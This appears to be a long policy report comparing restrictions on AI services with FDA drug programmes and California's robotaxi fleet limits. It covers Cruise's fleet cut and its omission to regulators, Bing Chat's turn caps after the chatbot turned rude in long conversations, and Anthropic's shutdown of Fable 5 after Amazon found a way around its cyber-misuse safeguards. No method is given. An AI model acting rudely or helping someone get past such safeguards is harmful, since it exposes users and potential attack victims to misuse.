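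Much of the problem was missing data. Nearly half of the manufacturers' assessments left out information the FDA had asked for, and the agency had no power to punish them. Of the 22 weaknesses the FDA had identified in earlier assessments, 19 remained in the next one. The law also required the FDA to evaluate the strictest elements of at least one programme a year, but by the end of 2011 it had done so only once, for isotretinoin. Officials and manufacturers had no figures on use from before that programme and could not separate the programme's effects from those of other changes. In 2016, Congress replaced the annual requirement with one to evaluate programmes "periodically".

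The table also shows that a leaflet is much easier to drop than a restriction. Almost all the leaflet-only programmes that ended did so because the FDA decided it could require leaflets without a REMS. Only one of the 32 strictest programmes had ended, although none had been running under the new law for four years.

The HHS Office of Inspector General returned to the subject in *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020), which found the effectiveness of the opioid programmes uncertain. Among other things, the office recommended that the FDA use a new registry of fentanyl patients to look for inappropriate prescriptions. In July 2025, it still listed that recommendation and three others as open.

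### The cost of restrictions and the end of clozapine's programme

Restrictions take up the time of staff who have other patients to look after. In testimony to the FDA for the National Center for Health Research, a former hospital pharmacist recalled that some orders for restricted drugs took an hour or more. A pharmacist with more than 300 orders to check in an eight-hour shift has about a minute and a half for each. The former pharmacist suspected that busy staff sometimes skipped the requirements. One person's recollection can't establish how often that happens, but making a safeguard more demanding may make people less likely to follow it.

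The FDA recently lifted a restriction on clozapine, an antipsychotic used to treat schizophrenia. The drug can cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of certain white blood cells that can lead to fatal infections. Patients, doctors and pharmacies all had to enrol in a programme, and doctors had to report the results of regular blood tests. A missing result could interrupt treatment even if the patient's blood was normal. Clozapine already had a strict programme when manufacturers were designing iPLEDGE, so it was restricted in some form for at least about two decades.

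In November 2024, the FDA convened two advisory committees to discuss the clozapine REMS. On 24 February 2025, it announced that it no longer expected anyone to take part in the programme, according to FDA's *Information on Clozapine*. It formally removed the REMS on 13 June. The FDA thus relieved patients and pharmacies of the programme's requirements almost four months before it completed the legal process. An AI regulator with a similar power could suspend a cap while it decided whether to abolish it.

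FDA (2025) explained that the agency had re-examined the programme and decided it was no longer necessary. The danger remains, as does the drug's strongest warning, and the FDA still recommends the same blood tests, but pharmacies can now dispense clozapine without seeing the results. Kuntz (2025) reported that the FDA expected this change to improve access to the drug.

The FDA asked whether the restriction on clozapine was still needed to keep the drug's benefits greater than its risks, given that doctors could monitor patients without it. By that standard, a regulator can lift a restriction even when the product is no safer than before. To find out whether the FDA was right, researchers will have to count both serious infections and the patients who start or stay on clozapine because it is easier to get.

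Some companies may want a restriction to continue. A manufacturer that controls a drug's distribution could use that control to keep out competitors, and the REMS law forbids companies from using the strictest elements to block or delay approval of a cheaper generic version. A costly restriction might likewise hurt an AI company with a large compliance department less than it hurts smaller rivals.

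### How far the comparison with AI goes

A drug reaches its patient through a doctor and a pharmacist, who know the patient's name, can refuse to supply the drug, and could lose their licences. Most people who use an AI model don't go through anyone like this, and its developer may not know who they are. An allowlist is the closest equivalent to a REMS, but the fentanyl programme shows that approving people once is not enough. Its prescribers had training and a professional duty to follow the rules, but many broke them when nobody checked.

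Drugs also change slowly. Natalizumab was the same drug in 2008 as in 2004, so evidence about its early patients still applied to later ones. An AI company may replace its model several times within the 18 months allowed for the first assessment of a REMS, so the evidence could describe a product that no longer exists. Attackers also study a company's restrictions on its model to find ways around them, which a virus does not do.

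Doctors can usually tell whether a patient is pregnant or has PML, but it is harder to establish that a chatbot contributed to a suicide, or that a fraudster could not have written the same email without a chatbot. Drugs also mostly injure the people who agreed to take them, although isotretinoin is an exception because it can harm a fetus. Many victims of AI incidents never used the model involved, so a registry of its users would miss them.

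An AI company is better placed than the FDA to measure how a restriction changes use. The FDA needed insurance claims to find out who was taking fentanyl, and it never had the earlier figures it needed to judge iPLEDGE. A company that serves a model from its own computers can count every request before and after a cut, including those it refuses, if it was already keeping records before the incident.

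## Regulators' records: robotaxi fleets, aircraft production and flights

In August 2023, California's vehicle regulator persuaded the robotaxi company Cruise to halve its driverless fleet in San Francisco after a string of incidents. This is a closer parallel to throttling a frontier model than any drug restriction is, because the regulator directly limited how many copies of an AI system could run at once. Less than ten weeks later, the same regulator ordered all of Cruise's driverless cars off the state's public roads.

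### From approval to a halved fleet

Two state agencies regulate robotaxis in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to test and deploy driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry passengers. Cruise, which General Motors mostly owned, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in early 2022 but could run it only at night, according to CalMatters (2023). On 10 August 2023, the commission voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours, Fortune (2023) reported.

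In January, the county's transportation authority had warned the commission about emergency calls over driverless cars that blocked traffic, sometimes for hours, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) reports that the city also asked the commission to make the companies meet safety requirements before expanding in steps. The commission instead let both companies expand without restriction.

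The day after the vote, nearly a dozen Cruise cars stopped along two blocks of the North Beach district and traffic backed up in every direction, Mission Local (2023) reported. On 16 August, several Cruise cars blocked a garbage truck that was trying to reverse. On the night of 17 August, a fire engine on its way to a call hit a Cruise car at an intersection and injured the passenger, though not severely. Another Cruise car collided with a vehicle elsewhere in the city that night.

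KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco* includes Cruise's account of the fire-engine crash. According to Cruise, its car had a green light, and the fire engine had moved into the oncoming lane to get past a red light. Buildings hid the engine until it was close, and the car detected the siren and braked, but too late. Cruise also said its cars had encountered emergency vehicles more than 168,000 times in the first seven months of the year. Most of that week's reports lacked such a total, which is needed to calculate a crash rate, but it doesn't show how many of those encounters delayed a fire crew.

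Within two days of the crash, the DMV had asked Cruise to halve its fleet and Cruise had agreed. Cruise could run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night, according to the DMV's statement, which Mission Local printed in full. If each limit was exactly half the previous number, Cruise had been running about 100 cars by day and 300 by night.

The DMV wanted the cut to last until it had finished investigating and Cruise had taken "appropriate corrective actions to improve road safety". It set no end date and no required incident rate or number of miles without an incident. Cruise therefore knew roughly what it had to do, but not how the DMV would judge whether it had done enough.

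The cut was voluntary because the DMV had no power to order one. According to the State Assembly's paper, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit at the time. It reminded Cruise of that power in its statement, so Cruise knew when it agreed to a smaller fleet that it might otherwise lose the whole fleet. Cruise did not concede that its cars were dangerous, and its spokesperson said the company clearly improved road safety overall.

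### What halving the fleet could do

Halving the fleet did not change the risk per mile, because the remaining cars ran the same software. It halved total mileage only if each remaining car drove as far as before.

A cap that halves a robotaxi fleet might cut total miles by less than half. If the same number of people want rides, each car could spend less time waiting for a passenger and more time driving with one. A cap on miles would avoid this, but officials can count cars on a street more easily than they can check a company's mileage.

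The cut may have reduced one kind of harm by more than half. Some of the August incidents involved several Cruise cars getting stuck together. If cars get in each other's way when they happen to meet, the risk depends on the number of possible pairs. Halving the fleet from 300 cars to 150 reduces that number from 44,850 to 11,175, or by about three-quarters. But if the cars all stop because of a shared fault, such as a lost network connection, the number stuck falls only by half.

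The cut also had effects that Cruise's own record doesn't show. Passengers who couldn't get a Cruise car presumably took a Waymo, hired a human driver, drove themselves or stayed at home. If Cruise was right that its cars were safer than human drivers, some of those trips became more dangerous. But the cut also made the streets safer, even for people who never used a robotaxi, if the city was right about blocked fire engines.

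The DMV had limited means of finding out. According to the State Assembly's paper, companies with a deployment permit did not have to send it crash data, though they did, and it learned of stalled cars only through social media and news reports. The transportation authority had already suspected that the public reported only a fraction of these stops, because most of the known ones happened late at night, when few people were around to notice. The commission's vote had also drawn attention to robotaxis, so some of the apparent surge in August may have come from people watching more closely, and a quieter September could have come from people watching less closely.

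### The collision of 2 October

At 9.29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing a San Francisco street against a red light. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too. It stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath it, and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to seven miles an hour by the DMV's account. The Nissan's driver fled.

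Most of what the public knows about the following weeks comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise and General Motors. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the utilities commission.

The August cut was very probably still in force when the collision happened on 2 October. The DMV doesn't seem to have announced an end to it before then, and the department's director already had an appointment at Cruise's offices on 3 October to discuss expanding the fleet. On 16 October, a DMV official hinted that the department wanted to deal with the collision before moving on to Cruise's "ramp up plan". A week later, a Cruise executive was trying to find out why the DMV had not answered the company's request to expand. When the DMV grounded the fleet, CalMatters put its size at about 150 cars, which matches the night-time limit.

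Cruise had its worst accident while running half its fleet. This doesn't show that the cut failed, because driving fewer miles reduces the chance of an accident but doesn't eliminate it. Cruise described the accident as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. Suppose that such accidents happen once in five million miles on average, and that the halved fleet drove 15,000 miles a day for the 45 days after the cut. The chance of at least one such accident was then 13 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for a full fleet driving 30,000 miles a day.

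The accident rate in that calculation is little more than a guess, because one accident in five million miles is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate anywhere between one in 900,000 miles and one in 200 million. If there had been no accident that autumn, that would have been equally weak evidence that the cut had worked.

The collision does illustrate one advantage of cutting volume, which is that a smaller fleet reduces the risk from faults nobody has found yet. The DMV's concerns in August were about blocked streets and emergency vehicles, and nothing in those incidents suggested that a car would pull over with a person trapped beneath it. If Cruise had fixed every fault those incidents revealed but kept its full fleet, this fault would have remained in twice as many cars.

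Krisher (2023) reported that in November, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to fix this fault with a software update that would keep them stationary after a similar collision.

### What Cruise told the DMV

By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Some of them briefed officials that day. They planned to play the DMV a 45-second video of the accident and answer questions. They did not mention the dragging, and nobody at the DMV asked about it.

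DMV officials said the video Cruise played at the meeting ended when the car first stopped. Nearly all the Cruise employees there said they had played the whole video, although several recalled that a poor internet connection had interrupted it. The DMV learned about the dragging from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, and received the full video on 13 October. Three days later, state officials directly accused Cruise of misleading them.

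Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It concluded that Cruise had probably played the full video, or tried to, but that the officials may well have been unable to see the crucial part. It found no proof that anyone had meant to deceive them. It blamed poor leadership, errors of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

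There are good reasons for some caution about the finding on intent. Quinn Emanuel worked for the companies it was investigating and interviewed none of the regulators. An examination of the presenter's computer could not establish which video he had played. Some employees remembered hearing that a colleague felt relieved after the meeting because the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging. Stanford CIS (2024) also pointed out that the firm was still reviewing documents when it published its findings and could not interview some staff, partly because of layoffs. However, Cruise's leaders accept that their team never told the DMV about the dragging in words, and Quinn Emanuel considered the argument over the video "beside the point" for that reason.

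The timing made the omission worse, because the DMV's director had come to Cruise's offices on a day originally set aside for discussing a larger fleet. To decide whether to lift the August cut, the DMV needed to know how the cars behaved in an emergency, and the people who knew most about that were asking for more cars. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model fits this situation well, because in it a regulator adjusts a quota only in response to what it has learned for itself.

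Cruise's cars also stayed on the road for 22 days after the collision. The company had a written procedure for its most serious incidents, which covered steps from stabilising the scene to planning the following weeks. At least one employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff had abandoned the procedure on the night of the collision because it took too much manual work.

### Suspension, and two ways back

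On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to deploy and test cars without a driver. It gave two main reasons. The car's behaviour raised doubts about how the whole fleet would respond to a collision with a pedestrian, and Cruise's silence had made it harder to judge the danger. The utilities commission then suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers, KQED reported. Cruise could still test its cars with a safety driver. Within days, it stopped driverless operations across the country.

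The DMV was much more specific about what would end the suspension than it had been about the August cut. Among other things, it asked Cruise for:

- an analysis of the root cause of the accident;
- the changes Cruise had made, and how it had tested and validated them;
- a revised analysis of the hazards to pedestrians and other vulnerable road users;
- an explanation of why Cruise had not shared complete data at the start.

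Even this list contained no target for crashes or incident-free miles. We cannot tell how the DMV would have applied it, because Cruise never regained its driverless permits. General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi service.

In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign, and the DMV quickly took away the company's permit. NHTSA traced the crash to small rounding errors that had caused the driving software to shut itself off, and it accepted Pony.ai's repair. By late 2022, after this diagnosis and repair, the DMV had let the company drive again, but only with a safety driver. The recall covered only three cars, so the public lost very little while the DMV waited. The public would lose far more from a similar wait if millions of people used the service.

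### California's power to order a cut

In April 2026, the DMV gave itself the power, which it had lacked in 2023, to make a company run fewer cars each day in any area the department chooses (California DMV, *Order to Adopt*). It can also shrink the operational design domain (the roads, places and weather in which the cars may drive), shorten the cars' hours, or require a test driver or support worker on board. It can combine these measures, and the list is not exhaustive. When it proposed the change, California DMV (2025) described "incremental enforcement measures" for incidents that do not call for a full suspension.

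There are two routes to a restriction on a deployment permit.

| | With notice | Immediate |
|---|---|---|
| Main grounds | An unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury; misleading information; an unanswered request for information; any breach of the deployment rules | An imminent hazard; misrepresented safety information; functions the company did not disclose; an open federal recall of the driving system |
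| When it starts | After 30 days' written notice | At once |
| Time to request a hearing | 10 days, for a hearing before the order starts | 5 days |
| When the DMV must hold the hearing | Before the order starts; otherwise the order waits for the decision | Within 21 days of the request |
| While the company waits | It can keep operating as before | The restriction stays in force |

The 30-day route would have been too slow in August 2023, when the DMV obtained a fleet cut within two days of the fire-engine crash. To act that quickly under the new rules, the department would have to find an imminent hazard, and it might hesitate to make that finding over a series of traffic jams and one minor injury. It may therefore keep asking companies to cut their fleets voluntarily, and they have more reason to agree now that the DMV can order the same cut.

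The rules leave much to the department's judgement. They don't define "unreasonable risk" or "imminent hazard" by a number of crashes, and they don't limit the size or length of a cut. After a restriction, as after a suspension, a company must stop deploying "affected" vehicles. If the DMV has cut a fleet by half, "affected" presumably means the half above the limit, but the rules don't state this. They also don't specify what a company must prove at a hearing on an immediate restriction, although they do for suspensions and revocations.

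To have a restriction lifted, a company sends the DMV data describing how it has dealt with the problems that led to the restriction. Once the DMV is satisfied, it must lift the restriction. The DMV has no deadline for deciding, and the restriction doesn't expire, so a cautious or overworked department could leave it in place indefinitely, a weakness American drug restrictions share.

This procedure suits a fault that engineers can identify and repair. It would be harder to use after a month like August 2023, when Cruise's cars were involved in a stalled queue, a blocked truck and two crashes with no obvious common cause. A company in that position could only show that incidents had become rarer, and with half its fleet parked, it would need twice as long to drive enough miles to show this.

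### Counting stalled cars

The 2026 rules also give the DMV some of the information it lacked in 2023. Companies with a deployment permit must now report their crashes to the department and send it quarterly figures on miles driven and on "immobilizations", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive it away or retrieve it. For each immobilization, they report how long the car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether other cars from the same company got stuck at the same time.

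With such reports, the DMV could have calculated how often Cruise's cars stalled per mile before it asked for the cut. It would still have had trouble measuring the cut's effect, because robotaxi companies have to report the date and time of each immobilization but only a quarterly total for mileage. A cut in mid-August falls in the middle of a quarter, so the DMV could separate the incidents before the cut from those after it, but not the miles. It would need to ask the company for more detail, which it can do.

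Many of the objections to the draft rules concerned how much information companies would have to provide. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records what the department did about them:

- Commenters objected to reporting every disengagement, meaning each time a car left autonomous mode, because many were routine or precautionary. The DMV agreed that these reports had given it little insight into safety. It replaced them with reports of failures that stop the system from driving reliably.
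- Companies that run heavy trucks objected to listing every route in advance. The DMV dropped the list but kept its limits on where those trucks can go. It said it would rely on each company's safety case, on regular data and on requests for information after incidents.
- After comments about safety cases, the structured arguments that a vehicle is safe, the DMV decided to ask for a description of how the evidence supports the argument. It no longer expects companies to submit all the evidence, which can be highly technical and very long.

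The first change should make the figures more useful, since a count full of harmless events can hide a rise in dangerous ones. The other two give the DMV less information before cars reach the road, so it will depend more on noticing problems afterwards, and its new power to restrict a fleet becomes more important. They also mean the department may have to decide whether to lift a restriction based on a company's summary of its own evidence, which is uncomfortably close to its position with Cruise.

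The California DMV also changed the rules for a much faster kind of restriction. Under a 2024 state law, emergency officials can send a company a message ordering it to keep its driverless cars out of an area. The draft rules would have required companies to certify that their cars would leave or avoid the area within two minutes and stay away until the agency that sent the message gave clearance. Commenters complained that the draft went further than the law. Under the final definition, the ban expires after a period set by the official unless the official extends it, whereas the DMV's own fleet limits stay in place until someone lifts them.

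A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed why officials might want such powers. With traffic signals out, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, according to the State Assembly's paper. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have cars moved, and on one call they were on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets.

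Fleet size matters a great deal in this type of failure. The cars all needed help at once, and Waymo had a limited number of staff to help them. If 300 cars need help at the same moment and staff can handle 10 a minute, the last car waits 30 minutes and the average wait is about 15. With 150 cars, both waits halve. Half as many cars each block the road for half as long on average, so total blocking time falls by three-quarters. The same would be true of any AI service whose safety depends on a fixed number of human reviewers.

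### Waymo leaves the freeways

In 2026, after a series of errors on freeways, Waymo limited where its cars could drive but did not change the size of its fleet. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the sequence of events as Waymo reported it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car drives past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix |
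| 19 April | Five cars do the same |
| 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee begins a series of meetings and restricts freeway driving |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed freeway lanes |
| 19 May | The committee meets and restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 16 June | Waymo begins to update the software |
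| 25 June | Cars begin to return to freeways |
| 29 June | All driverless cars have the new software |

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all owned by Waymo. The record lists no injuries. The danger listed is a greater potential for collisions when a car drives at speed through a construction zone. Waymo thus acted on warning signs, before the fault had seriously hurt anyone. It met the day after each group of errors, although it did not act on the single error of 11 April for nine days.

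Limiting where the cars drove made sense because Waymo knew the fault appeared on freeways. If freeways accounted for a tenth of its driving, avoiding them would cut its miles by a tenth and prevent every error of this kind, while halving the fleet would cut its miles by half and prevent only about half the errors. Cruise did not have this option in August 2023 because its incidents had happened in several districts and had little in common except the cars.

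Leaving the freeways carried its own risks. Some trips that would have used a freeway presumably moved to ordinary streets, where cars meet more pedestrians and cyclists, and other passengers may have switched to human drivers. The recall record contains no estimate of either effect, so any verdict on the 37-day freeway ban is a judgement. The ban was probably worthwhile, because the fault could send cars towards road workers at high speed.

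Waymo's two restrictions ended on different terms, and only the second required the company to understand the fault. In April, Waymo kept its cars off freeways until it had introduced measures to help them detect and respond to closures. The May restriction lasted until Waymo had identified and dealt with the root causes.

The May errors suggest, but don't prove, that the first condition was too weak. The record doesn't show when the April restriction ended or whether it ever applied in the Bay Area. The mistakes also differed. In Phoenix, the cars had missed signs for planned closures, while in the Bay Area they had driven between cones, partly because the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Measures that made cars aware of planned closures might have worked perfectly and still not prevented the Bay Area mistakes.

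The June update addressed both problems. It improved the cars' ability to recognise construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and let its remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a construction zone. The recall record lists these changes but no test results, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the evidence was when the cars returned.

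They could judge the results afterwards, but not as quickly as the number of errors suggests. Waymo listed 13 errors in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. If those errors had been independent, then by the rule of three, nine days back on the freeways without another would have shown with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen. But they occurred on only three days, because one badly handled closure can affect several cars that run the same software. If we count days with errors instead of individual cars, Waymo would need 38 error-free days at its earlier volume of freeway driving to show the same.

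## Case reports: limits placed on AI services after incidents

Companies that run chatbots and language models have also limited their services after incidents, and these limits are the closest examples of throttling a frontier model. Like a medical case report, an account of one of these limits can show how quickly the company acted and what side effects followed, but not that the limit worked, because the problem might have gone away anyway. The public also hears mainly about limits that companies announce, so we know little about the ones they imposed quietly or considered and rejected.

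Microsoft imposed a cap, then raised it in steps. Character.AI lowered a cap before imposing a ban. Anthropic withdrew two models after a government order that covered only some of the models' users.

### Bing Chat's five-turn conversations

In February 2023, Microsoft was testing a chatbot in its Bing search engine with early users. In some long conversations the chatbot strayed off topic or became rude, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Fortune (2023) also reported mistakes, including wrong financial calculations and confusion about the current year.

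On 17 February, Microsoft limited each conversation with Bing to 5 turns and each user to 50 turns a day, counting a question and its answer as one turn. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that very long conversations could confuse the model. After the fifth turn, the earlier text was cleared and the user had to start a new topic.

The daily cap limits how much each person can use the chatbot. The conversation cap hardly limits total use, since a user can have ten short conversations instead of one long one, but it prevents the long conversations in which the fault appeared. Suppose the chatbot misbehaves once in 100,000 turns during the first five turns of a conversation and once in 1,000 after that, and one turn in twenty comes that late. A million turns then produce about 60 incidents, 50 of them after the fifth turn. If users respond to the cap by starting new conversations,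 the total falls to about 10 for the same number of turns. Cutting everyone's use by a twentieth instead would prevent only about three incidents.

A company can design a cap like this only if it has some idea of the cause. Microsoft believed that long conversations were the problem, so its cap on conversation length is closer to a capability restriction than to a cut in volume. O'Brien and colleagues use "capability restriction" for measures such as giving a model less memory of earlier text.

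Microsoft expected few people to mind the cap, saying that the vast majority found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. But the cap also cut short conversations that were longer than 5 turns and had fewer than 50 messages, which the second figure leaves out. Windows Central reported a backlash on social media, and Microsoft began raising the caps the following week.

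| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| The following week | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| Early March | 10 | 120 |
| 13 March | 15 | 150 |
| By 31 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Both caps rose sixfold in 15 weeks. Raising them gradually made sense because the first cap hid the fault. If every conversation ends by turn 5, even a long period without incidents cannot show how the model behaves on turn 12. Microsoft had to learn that from its own tests or by allowing longer conversations, and small increases limited how much new behaviour users encountered at once.

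It is much less clear what Microsoft checked before each increase. In its first notice, the company said only that it would look into raising the caps as it received more feedback. User approval can be a poor guide to harm, as OpenAI later learned with GPT-4o. A vice-president said Microsoft had tested the increase to 20 and 200 turns, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023). The executives' tweets announcing the increases of 13 March and 1 June, reprinted by OnMSFT (2023) and in Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023), include the new limits but no error rates.

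Even a count of strange answers before and after 17 February would have been hard to interpret, because Microsoft was making other changes that could have improved the chatbot's behavior. It told Fortune that it had already updated the service several times in response to feedback. Soon after imposing the caps, it said in *The new Bing and Edge* that it would test a setting that let people choose a more precise or more creative tone. Microsoft could have learned more by recording the turn at which each bad answer occurred. If answers got worse at turn 11 once the cap allowed it, Microsoft would have had a reason to return the cap to 10.

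Per-user caps also set no limit on total use. In March, while the caps were in force, Microsoft said that Bing had passed 100 million daily users, partly thanks to the chatbot, according to Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing*. Many of those people may have searched without using the chatbot. But if the number of people chatting doubles, a cap must halve each person's use to keep the total the same.

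### Character.AI's shrinking daily limit

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters or imitate celebrities. On 29 October 2025, it announced that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended chats by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that until then, the company would limit their chat time to two hours a day at first, then progressively less.

The decision followed pressure from lawmakers and lawsuits alleging that the chatbots had harmed children, according to the journalist Rachel Metz. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that families had been filing such suits for about a year. Although the limit took effect soon after it was announced, it came long after the first public allegations. The company set no criterion for reversing the limit because it meant the limit to end in a ban for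 minors, while adults kept their access.

The argument for phasing out the chats is that stopping them suddenly might itself hurt people. A bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that some children could be at risk of self-harm or suicide when they lost their chatbots, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. The article also describes a 14-year-old boy in Florida who had spent days on end confiding in a chatbot. He became despondent after his mother took away his phone, and after his death she interpreted his despondency as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. A single case is not enough to separate the effect of losing the chatbot from the effect of having become so attached to it. A Character.AI spokesperson said the company was introducing the ban slowly and had consulted experts on teenagers' online safety.

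The equation in the theory section leaves out the harm of losing a product, because it is written so that less exposure can only help. When users depend on the product, the operator has to add that harm. A gradual limit reduces it but prolongs the exposure.

Suppose the daily limit falls evenly from two hours to nothing over 27 days. A teenager who usually chats for five hours a day could chat for up to about 27 hours in total, compared with 135 without a limit. But the largest drop, from five hours to two, comes on the first day. A teenager who chats for half an hour a day would notice nothing until the last week. A uniform limit is therefore most abrupt for the heaviest users, who are probably the most dependent. Reducing each person's usual time by a fixed share each week would be gentler on them, though it would also let them chat for longer.

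Any such limit depends on knowing who is under 18. Character.AI announced a new age-checking system, and Bloomberg Government reported doubts about how well it would work. A 15-year-old who passes as an adult keeps full access, and one who is caught may move to another company's chatbot, which may have weaker protections. In both cases, Character.AI would record minors' chat time falling to zero, even if the children were no better off.

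The age limit gives researchers a useful comparison. People aged 17 and 18 are much alike and see the same news, but only the 17-year-olds were due to lose their chats. If self-harm fell among 17-year-olds after November but not among 18-year-olds, that would be fairly good evidence that the ban had helped.

Most teenagers may never have used Character.AI, so the ban's effect would be hard to detect across a whole age group. Suppose 2 per cent of 17-year-olds used it and the ban halved their risk. Self-harm in the age group would then fall by only 1 per cent. If self-harm normally affects one person in 200 a year, a study would need about 32 million people in each group to detect that drop, according to the sample-size formula Microsoft uses for its rollouts. That is far more than the number of 17-year-olds in the United States. Researchers would have to follow Character.AI's users instead,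 including those who left.

### An order that shut out everyone

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a few vetted partners working on cybersecurity. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. On 11 June, Amazon told the Trump administration that its researchers had found a way around some safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks.

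Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's own accounts give the following sequence, in US Eastern time.

| Date in June and July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 June, evening | Amazon contacts officials; at least five other companies call then or the next morning |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
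| 12 June, 5.21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an order to bar all foreign nationals |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets more than 100 US organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a stricter filter |

The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Americans could have kept their access, but Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so in less than five hours it had cut off everyone. Its other models stayed available.

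The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. An allowlist might have worked. In a hypothetical case described by O'Brien and colleagues, Company A had approved its most important customers in advance, so it could exempt them as soon as it imposed a cap. Anthropic had a list of vetted partners for Mythos 5, but agreeing which organisations could have the model back took two weeks of negotiation. The letter of 26 June also had to cover those organisations' foreign employees explicitly, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Otherwise, a listed company might have needed to check every engineer's citizenship.

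Officials gave several reasons for the order, so it was never clear what would end it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, another official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

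Each reason suggests a different condition for lifting the order. Anthropic could repair a safeguard but could not secure the government's computers. When Lutnick withdrew the order, he cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted it was not immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials.

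### The dispute over severity

Officials considered the Amazon finding a threat to national security. Fox Business reported that the workaround had unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because none exceeded Mythos's level.

Anthropic considered it minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, said the results the company had seen involved simple, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic later tested a range of weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and reported that they could do the same work. It also argued that narrow ways around safeguards are unavoidable, so recalling every model with one would stop nearly all new releases.

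The disagreement is essentially about whether attackers could do as much harm with another model. If a model already on the market is just as useful to them, they can switch to it, and withdrawing Fable 5 prevents almost nothing. But even a short shutdown could prevent serious harm if Fable 5 is far more dangerous than any substitute once someone gets past its safeguards.

Most outside experts who commented agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research report, which Anthropic had shown her. Matt O'Brien (2026) of the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, had reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risks that other public models don't also pose.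 More than 100 security specialists and executives signed a letter asking the government to lift the order. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Executives Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* reported that the signers called Anthropic's Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

These witnesses aren't all disinterested, since Anthropic had a lot of money at stake and many of the people who signed the letter use such models in their work. But Anthropic named the models it had compared, so outsiders with the report could check its claim. Anthropic said that officials gave it only verbal evidence before the shutdown, and that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre had found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic's view of this finding, although officials may have had information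 they did not release.

Officials may still have been right to act on 12 June, when they had known of the finding for less than a day. By the rule in the statistics section, if leaving a dangerous model available is 19 times as harmful as wrongly cutting a safe one, a 5 per cent chance of danger is enough to justify a cut. A suspension for one weekend might well have met that test. An 18-day suspension is harder to justify on the same grounds, because the comparison with weaker models could probably have been done in the first few days.

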